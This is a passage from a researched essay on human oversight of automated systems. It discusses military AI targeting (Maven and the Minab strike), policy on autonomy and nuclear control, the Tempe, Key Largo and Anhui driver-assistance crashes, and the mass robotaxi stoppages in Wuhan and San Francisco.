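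Palantir also changed Maven after the strike. According to a person familiar with the work, the software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the software had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that other entries had problems too.

Some Centcom staff had assumed they already had roughly this check. Its usefulness depends on how many outdated entries it detects, and nobody has published that figure. Centcom could measure it by adding entries with known errors, such as schools and clinics under old military labels, to a copy of the target list. Until staff know the result, they can't tell how much to trust a target that the software hasn't flagged. The software also can't find a note like the analyst's from 2019 unless somebody connects it to the system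 that contains the note.

### What speed is worth in war

Commanders have strong reasons to want fast targeting. The first-day strikes on Iran were meant to paralyse its armed forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 March, a retaliatory Iranian strike on a makeshift operations centre in Kuwait killed six American soldiers. A missile launcher that survives the first hours can move, hide and fire, so delaying a strike to verify one target may lead to deaths elsewhere.

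The argument is strongest for targets that move. Albergotti reports that military AI is mostly designed to find moving targets or identify unknown ones, while a fixed compound comes from a list prepared long in advance. The military needs to strike a building quickly on the day of the attack, but it has years beforehand to verify the target. It could keep the surprise of a large first strike and still leave out any building that nobody had checked against a recent image. The drawback is that a few real military targets would survive the first day, but commanders could strike them later.

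Fast software can also create time for review. If Maven cuts several hours of planning to minutes, staff could spend some of the time saved looking at images. In the Iran campaign, that time seems to have gone into hitting more targets. More targets mean more wrong strikes even if accuracy stays the same. An error rate of 0.5% means one wrong strike in 200 targets and five in 1,000. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review".

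### What US policy asks of commanders

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive distinguishes weapons that attack only targets a person has selected from those that can select and attack targets by themselves. Most weapons of the second kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles.

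The directive does not require a human in the loop for every shot. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a deliberately flexible term. Human judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling each attack.

As far as anyone knows, people approved the target at Minab and chose the coordinates the missiles flew to. The strike could therefore satisfy a rule about human judgement even though that judgement relied on a false record. The directive also concerns weapons, whereas Maven is software for planning and advice.

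A broader US initiative, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), fits the case better. It covers military AI in general and calls for training people to understand a system's limits well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Centcom staff who expected a check that Maven did not perform lacked this understanding. Dozens of other countries have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

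### Chinese military writers on AI advice

Chinese officers and military researchers have discussed the same problem for years, mostly with future wars in mind. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), last fought a major war in 1979. Official military media have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Software that assesses the battlefield and proposes plans could make up for some of this inexperience.

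In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania describes Chinese military thinkers who expect combat to become too fast for the human mind, so that commanders would have to leave many decisions to machines. Commentaries in the PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, tend to be more cautious and argue that AI should assist commanders while people make the final decision. The Communist Party has a political reason to agree, since it insists on controlling the military.

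Other Chinese experts doubt that the advice would be good enough. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, examines 59 Chinese-language journal articles whose authors worry about poor military data, networks that an enemy could disrupt, and systems too opaque or unreliable for commanders to trust. The lack of data is a particular problem for an army without recent combat experience. It would have to train its models largely on exercises and simulations, so a real war would be a severe case of distribution shift.

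Inexperienced commanders have the most to gain from AI advice but are the least able to recognise when it is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones. Published articles do not show how PLA units use AI in practice, so it is hard to say which of these views has prevailed.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

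On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so jointly. The statement is short and includes no means of verification. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, but a public commitment by both presidents makes it harder for either military to argue for an automatic launch system.

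The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but leaves open what AI may do before that point, such as interpreting satellite data or advising a president that an attack is under way. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* went further and included a commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. People could still pass on a machine's mistake, as they did with the wrong classification at Minab, and a president might have only minutes to question it.

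In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles and rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the system. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing.

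## Drivers who supervise automated cars

A driver who supervises an automated car is a human on the loop, who has to correct the car's error before it hits something. The driver may have two or three seconds to do this, after hours in which nothing went wrong, while Petrov had minutes to question a machine's report.

### Who has to watch the road

The engineering association SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, drivers may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. Level 4 cars, such as driverless taxis, need no driver within the area they are designed for.

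Tesla's Autopilot and Xiaomi's Navigate on Autopilot are both Level 2 systems. A Tesla driver using Autopilot must brake and steer "just as if the system is not engaged", according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Uber's test car did all the driving on mapped routes, but its software was still in development, so Uber employed an operator to watch it.

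### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
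|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Not moving or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

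The sensors tracked Herzberg for all 5.6 seconds, but the software discarded her previous positions whenever it changed her label, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough to show movement, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in that lane would travel along it. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign.

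The software planned the car's path as if the current label were correct, even though the constant relabelling was good evidence that it might not be. A system designed to use that evidence could have slowed down early. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In the company's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

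The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless braking. The operator got no alert during the pause. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the force could build up, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. The car therefore sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, planned a gentle slowdown and hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

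Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle such emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

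Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. She was alone because Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars about five months earlier. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the videos. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

Uber's converted Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the others. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, found much the same on a test track. The factory system only has to brake when a driver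 makes a mistake, and a machine can keep monitoring for such mistakes much more easily than a person can.

### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

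The two sides agreed on many of the facts before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to see because he was looking for his phone on the floor.

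McGee had also made the car less safe by pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. The display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away, a distance that took 11 seconds to cover at his speed.

Tesla had plenty of evidence about how McGee used the system. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", which the car records when a driver repeatedly ignores its attention warnings. After a strikeout he often put the car in park, shifted back into drive and resumed using Autopilot. The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane county road. McGee told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much", according to Fortune's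 *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* puts the total award at $329 million, with $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla owes its 33% share of the compensation, about $43 million, plus the punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. McGee was not on trial because he had already settled.

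Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that there was enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

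### Anhui, 2025

At about 10.44 p.m. on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with Navigate on Autopilot engaged (Caixin Global, 2025). The driver had turned the system on less than 20 minutes earlier and had already received alerts for not holding the wheel (Fortune, 2025). The car entered a roadworks zone and hit a concrete barrier, killing three university students.

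Xiaomi published a timeline, which Carscoops summarises. The system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to brake. One second later the driver took over, steered left and pressed the brake to 31%. After another second the brake was at 38%. The car was still moving at 97 km/h when it hit the barrier.

Reports differ on the time between the warning and the impact. TechNode (2025) gives no more than three seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over, which makes it nearly four seconds after the warning. Xiaomi released times in whole seconds, so its data may not show which figure is right. Unlike the Tempe crash, this one has no independent reconstruction to compare with the company's account.

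The car was the standard version, which lacked lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light (TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data*). Lidar might have detected the barrier earlier, but nobody has shown this. In June 2026 another SU7 without lidar drove into a mound of earth on an unopened road with its lane-centring system on. 24tv.ua's *Xiaomi SU7 перелетів через земляний насип через збій системи безпеки* reports that the car did not brake and that the driver, who was unhurt, saw the mound too late. Video suggests the mound was visible from far away, so an attentive driver probably could have stopped. Xiaomi's 2026 model has lidar as standard.

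### How much time a driver needs

*Takeover time* is the time a driver needs to regain control after a warning. According to TechNode, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, measured an average response time of 2.3 seconds to an urgent alert. People take longer when nothing seems urgent. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers who could take over in their own time needed between about 2 and 26 seconds.

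The table compares the three warnings with the distance a car needs to stop. The stopping distances are for hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared.

| | Tempe | Key Largo | Anhui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the warning | 65 km/h | 100 km/h | 116 km/h |
| Time from warning to impact | 0.2 s | 1.65 s | about 3 s |
| Distance travelled in that time | 4 m | 46 m | about 90 m |
| Braking distance | 20 m | 48 m | 65 m |
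| Braking distance plus a 2.3-second response | 62 m | 112 m | 139 m |

An average driver could not have stopped in time after any of these warnings. In Tempe and Key Largo, even a driver who braked instantly would have hit something. The driver in Anhui responded in about one second, much faster than average. If the impact came three seconds after the warning, the car would still have hit the barrier at roughly 35 km/h, even if the driver had braked fully from the moment of takeover. If the impact came after four seconds, the driver could have stopped the car. But the driver first had to work out, in the dark, what the obstacle was and whether to brake or steer around it.

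Chinese guidelines from September 2024 suggested giving drivers at least ten seconds to take control after a warning, according to TechNode. At 116 km/h, a car travels 322 metres in that time. Tesla's manual gives its forward collision warning a range of up to 525 feet (160 metres), about half that distance. A car whose sensors have that range cannot give ten seconds' warning of a barrier at that speed, so the driver has to be watching the road before a warning sounds.

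Level 2 rules deal with this by allowing no takeover time, since the driver is legally driving throughout. This may be the only safe rule for such cars, but it requires people to stay alert while the car appears to need no help, which they do badly. The car's warnings are also hard to rely on, because the software has to detect a problem before it can warn about it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that this protects the technology and its maker at the expense of the nearest human operator.

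The criminal case against Vasquez went much as Elish would predict. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives within weeks of her death. Vasquez had time to prevent the crash, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber's decisions had left her alone in a car with the factory emergency braking turned off and a deliberate delay in Uber's own braking system, and she was the only person who faced charges. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

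McGee's case fits the idea less well. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a similar defence had worked in an earlier trial over a driver who had been drinking. This time the victims were bystanders, and the jury divided the blame. The split seems defensible, because McGee had 11 seconds in which he could have seen the junction, while Tesla had months of data on his inattention and let him reset the system by shifting gears. If the verdict stands, the company will pay far more than a third of the award.

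The driver in Anhui had less usable time than Vasquez or McGee, so blaming that driver alone would fit Elish's description most closely. Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that Tongling's authorities set up a special investigation team. No finding of fault appears to be public.

In all three cases, the automation was off at the moment of impact. Vasquez disengaged Uber's system by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the crash, Autopilot had switched itself off, and the driver in Anhui had taken over. After each crash, the company could truthfully say that its system was not driving at impact. Investigators therefore need data from well before the impact, which the maker usually holds. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the Benavides case (Electrek).

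### What regulators changed

The Anhui crash led Chinese regulators to finalise stricter rules for driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. It also told them not to test unfinished features on customers, and to get approval before sending certain software updates to cars already on the road.

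Under the same instructions, drivers must not be able to switch off attention monitoring. If a driver's hands are off the wheel for more than 60 seconds, the car must respond, for example by slowing down or pulling over. A car at 116 km/h travels almost two kilometres in that time, so the rule can help detect a driver who has fallen asleep but does little for one who looks away for five seconds. Cameras that track the driver's eyes would address that risk more directly.

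In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update. China's market regulator said the highway assistance system might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations. A mandatory safety standard is due in 2027. According to an October 2026 commentary on China.com, the ministry has also proposed that cars show a blue-green light whenever a Level 3 system is driving. Police and other drivers could then see who was supposed to be in control.

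American regulators have mostly acted after crashes. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and in 2017 it recommended that six carmakers find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. NHTSA can order recalls, but carmakers do not need its approval before they sell a driver-assistance system. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes in which such a system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact. After an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and strengthened Autopilot's attention warnings through a software update. In April 2024 the agency linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot and opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough.

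California's motor vehicle department brought a case against Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, arguing that names such as Autopilot misled buyers. By February 2026, Tesla had avoided a sales halt.

### What the safety statistics measure

Tesla argues that Autopilot prevents far more crashes than it causes. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that driving with Autopilot was more than six times as safe.

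Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, so miles driven with and without it are not comparable. Suppose every car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.5 on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles are on motorways, there would be 0.6 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 1.2 without it, making the system look twice as safe even though it had no effect.

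In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for motorway driving. The crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than with Tesla's basic safety features alone, but only 10% lower after the adjustment. Comparisons with the national average are weaker still, because Tesla's cars are newer than most and the company counts crashes differently from the police.

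Tesla counts crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact, which would include one like McGee's. But its figures describe the car and driver together. If a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a collision, the mile counts as a safe Autopilot mile. The figures can therefore show whether supervised driving is safe, but not how often the software would have crashed without supervision, or what share of its errors drivers catch (d in the formula). Estimating d would also require Tesla to publish how often drivers intervened and how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

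Uber's test cars had a good record, but they had driven too few miles for it to reveal much about rare errors. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that the company had recorded in autonomous mode across all its test sites, another vehicle hit the test car. Before Herzberg's death, the cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, a total of about 560,000 miles. American drivers average very roughly one death per 80 million miles.

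## Robotaxi fleets in Wuhan and San Francisco

A robotaxi is a Level 4 car with nobody behind the wheel to take over. A small remote staff helps cars across the fleet when their software gets stuck. This avoids relying on bored supervisors like the one in Tempe, but it works only if few cars need help at the same time. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, large numbers of cars stopped at once.

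### What remote staff do

In February 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer specific requests from a car's software, which can follow or reject their advice. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. Some companies give their staff more control. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report based on answers from seven US companies.

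A Waymo car sends a request to its human assistants when its software is uncertain, so a car that is confidently wrong sends no request. The assistants are therefore neither in the loop nor on the loop in the usual sense.

When a car requests help, the remote assistant can also give a wrong answer. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

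### The evening of 31 March in Wuhan

The Chinese technology company Baidu launched its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in 2021, and Wuhan became its largest market. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* estimates the fleet there at more than 1,000 cars, while Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) estimates it at about 400.

From about 8.57 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March 2026, people called the traffic police to report Apollo Go cars standing in the middle of the road. Early the next morning, police blamed a system failure, based on preliminary evidence, and said that all passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan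 caused by 'system failure', police say*. Other videos showed that some had been hit from behind.

The doors still opened, so a passenger's options depended mostly on where the car had stopped. One passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. When none had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds and got out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) repeats this account from another news outlet.

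Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with trucks speeding past on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026) reports that his calls from the car kept cutting off. After nearly two hours, at around 10 p.m., the car drove itself to the side of the road. He still didn't dare to get out, and called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at around 11 p.m. Ms Zhou, another passenger stranded on an elevated road, got away because a traffic officer happened to pass, but she still had to pay the fare.

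Help therefore came mostly from people who travelled to the cars, which is slow when many cars stop at once. If each car took a crew 20 minutes, ten crews would need more than three hours to deal with 100 cars.

### Theories about the cause

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the most likely cause was a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system, rather than a fault in the driving software (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Industry insiders quoted by HK01 suggested that something unexpected had triggered a safety check that made the cars stop.

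Both theories could be right, since a lost connection might have triggered the check. A communication failure is consistent with customer service staff blaming the network and with Lu's car eventually moving by itself. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents this explanation as fact but cites no evidence for it.

On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation. As of July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily reported in September that the company still hadn't. Until someone discloses the cause, outsiders can't tell whether Baidu has fixed the fault or only restarted the cars.

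### The San Francisco power cut

The causes in San Francisco are much clearer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

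The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, but they also sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo had disclosed to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself, which leaves about 64 in which somebody had to move it. Waymo later reported 64 retrievals, 62 by its staff or tow trucks and two by emergency workers, but the city recorded at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars.

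A stopped Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Waymo's hotline for emergency dispatchers, a second human safeguard, failed during the same emergency as the first. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the stoppages to cars losing contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo's account of the main cause is more convincing, because most cars drove on once they got an answer, but some may also have lost their connection. More staff can clear a backlog of requests, but they can't help cars whose requests don't reach them.

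### Why staffing for ordinary days fails

Suppose a company runs 300 cars, and each needs one minute of help an hour. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep five people busy. Requests don't arrive evenly, so the company needs some spare staff. If the cars get stuck independently of one another, more than 12 will need help at once only about 0.2% of the time, so a staff of 12 would seem more than enough.

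Now a power cut makes each car need help 20 times as often, so the work rises to 6,000 minutes an hour and requires 100 people. With that many, each car would drive for two minutes between one-minute requests for help. With only 12 people, the company can answer 12 requests a minute, so each of the 300 cars gets an answer every 25 minutes. Each car spends two of those minutes driving, one getting help and 22 waiting. The cars now spend most of their time blocking the road, even though the software may drive as well as it did the day before.

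The calculation for ordinary days went wrong because it assumed the cars get stuck independently. A power cut affects all of them at once, and because they run the same software, they tend to respond the same way. Human drivers at a dark traffic light also hesitate, but some go first and the others follow.

Waymo's 70 assistants can together provide 4,200 minutes of help an hour. If the 829 cars in San Francisco had each needed just over five minutes an hour, they would have fully occupied a staff of that size, leaving nobody for Waymo's other cities. Sharing staff between cities helps in a local emergency, but not when a faulty software update reaches the whole fleet.

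A company can prepare for a surge in requests for help by having more people on call or by making its cars send fewer requests. Waymo says it has done both. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), its managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that they could increase the number of assistants to meet demand, but they could not say how many extra people they had hired for emergencies. A software update gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

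The update in effect reduces how often the cars request human review. Dropping most checks was sensible if assistants nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do. But if they often prevented mistakes, the update reduced traffic jams at the risk of causing collisions. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often the assistants' answers changed what the cars did.

The update also addresses only one cause of trouble. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, several more stalled on the city's flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

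*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) includes an argument from Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, overload the mobile network and block roads all at once, so neither remote staff nor tow trucks could reach the cars. San Francisco wants companies to practise for such events with the emergency services, with requirements that grow with fleet size. A useful exercise would disconnect a few dozen cars without warning the remote staff, then measure how long it took to get them all off the road.

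### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't continue safely. Stopping seems the cautious choice, and it would have saved Elaine Herzberg's life in Tempe. On a quiet street, a needless stop delays a passenger by a few minutes.

A driver approaching the stopped car at 80 km/h needs about 82 metres to stop, assuming the same response time and braking as in the earlier table. Around a bend or behind a truck, the driver may not see it from that far away. The passenger must choose between staying in a car that others may hit and walking across the traffic.

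The harm also grows with the number of cars. Other vehicles can drive around one stopped taxi, but several stopped taxis can block a street for ambulances. If the software accounts only for the danger to its own car, a choice that is reasonable for one car can therefore do a lot of damage when hundreds make it at the same time.

Zhu thinks cars should ideally pull over instead of stopping in a traffic lane. To do so, a car must drive a little further while something is wrong, so its sensors and steering must still work without outside help. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one. He thinks less human involvement would have been safer. He has a point about this manoeuvre, because a car that needs permission to leave the road will get stuck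 whenever it can't get an answer.

### China's permit freeze and the 2027 standard

Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped the day after the outage. In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review the cars' safety. The authorities also stopped issuing permits to add Level 4 cars, start new tests or expand to new cities, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources.

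The freeze stopped every company from expanding, including those that had had no outage, but Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide continued to run their existing cars. If those cars depended on a connection as heavily as Baidu's may have, the freeze didn't make them any safer, though it gave regulators time to look for such weaknesses before the fleets grew.

China had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. The government has to balance these fears against its wish to compete with American companies.

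The national review ended in late June 2026, and some cities began issuing permits again, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. By then, Wuhan residents had seen Apollo Go cars on the road again, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that customers could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily described a limited restart that avoided the busy centre.

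Safety drivers would be more useful here than in the crashes in the previous section, because a stopped car gives them plenty of time to act. A safety driver could have moved Lu's car to the roadside within minutes. But paying one for every car would remove much of the financial reason for running robotaxis.

On 4 August the ministry announced China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, effective 1 July 2027. Manufacturers will have to manage risks throughout a car's life and test its automated driving in simulations, on closed courses and on public roads, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that cars must have an override that deactivates the system.

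An override is useful if a car keeps driving when it should stop, but it would have done little in Wuhan, where the cars had already stopped and most needed someone to drive them away. According to Ifeng, the draft completed in June required a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself. That rule is much more relevant to the Wuhan outage, and it could prevent a repeat if inspectors test it by cutting the connection in traffic. A manufacturer's assurance would be weaker evidence, since the failure may appear only when many cars lose contact together.

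### Do driverless cars crash less?

The main argument for removing the driver is that people cause many crashes. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the city. If that is right, a few nights of blocked streets would be a poor reason to bring human drivers back.

Baidu makes a similar claim with less detail. In November 2026 its founder, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers (Gasgoo, 2026, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*). Waymo's figure is better evidence because it specifies a city and a type of crash. Tony Han, who runs WeRide, was more cautious about the industry as a whole and expected autonomous cars to be ten times safer than humans within a decade (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi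 licenses over a glitch*).

Waymo's figure still comes from Waymo, which benefits from it. As with Tesla's figures for Autopilot, the figure also depends on whether the human drivers used for comparison drove in similar conditions. Serious crashes are rare, so a few more or fewer could change the percentage noticeably.

Deaths are rarer still. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 208 million a year. Human drivers would cause between two and three deaths over that distance, at the rough American average of one death per 80 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly, they would still have about a 7% chance of going a year without a death. City streets usually have fewer deaths per mile than fast rural roads, so a fair test would need more miles.

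Crash rates also leave out some harms, such as a patient waiting 40 minutes longer for an ambulance. A good record on ordinary days doesn't show how a fleet would behave in an earthquake. Crash rates measure the cars and their remote assistants together, so if the assistants prevent many collisions, the rate would rise in an emergency that cut off their contact with the cars.

### Who disclosed what

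China acted more forcefully after its outage, but the public learned more about the one in San Francisco.

| | Wuhan | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cars or stoppages | A traffic officer's estimate | Waymo's count, in a regulatory filing |
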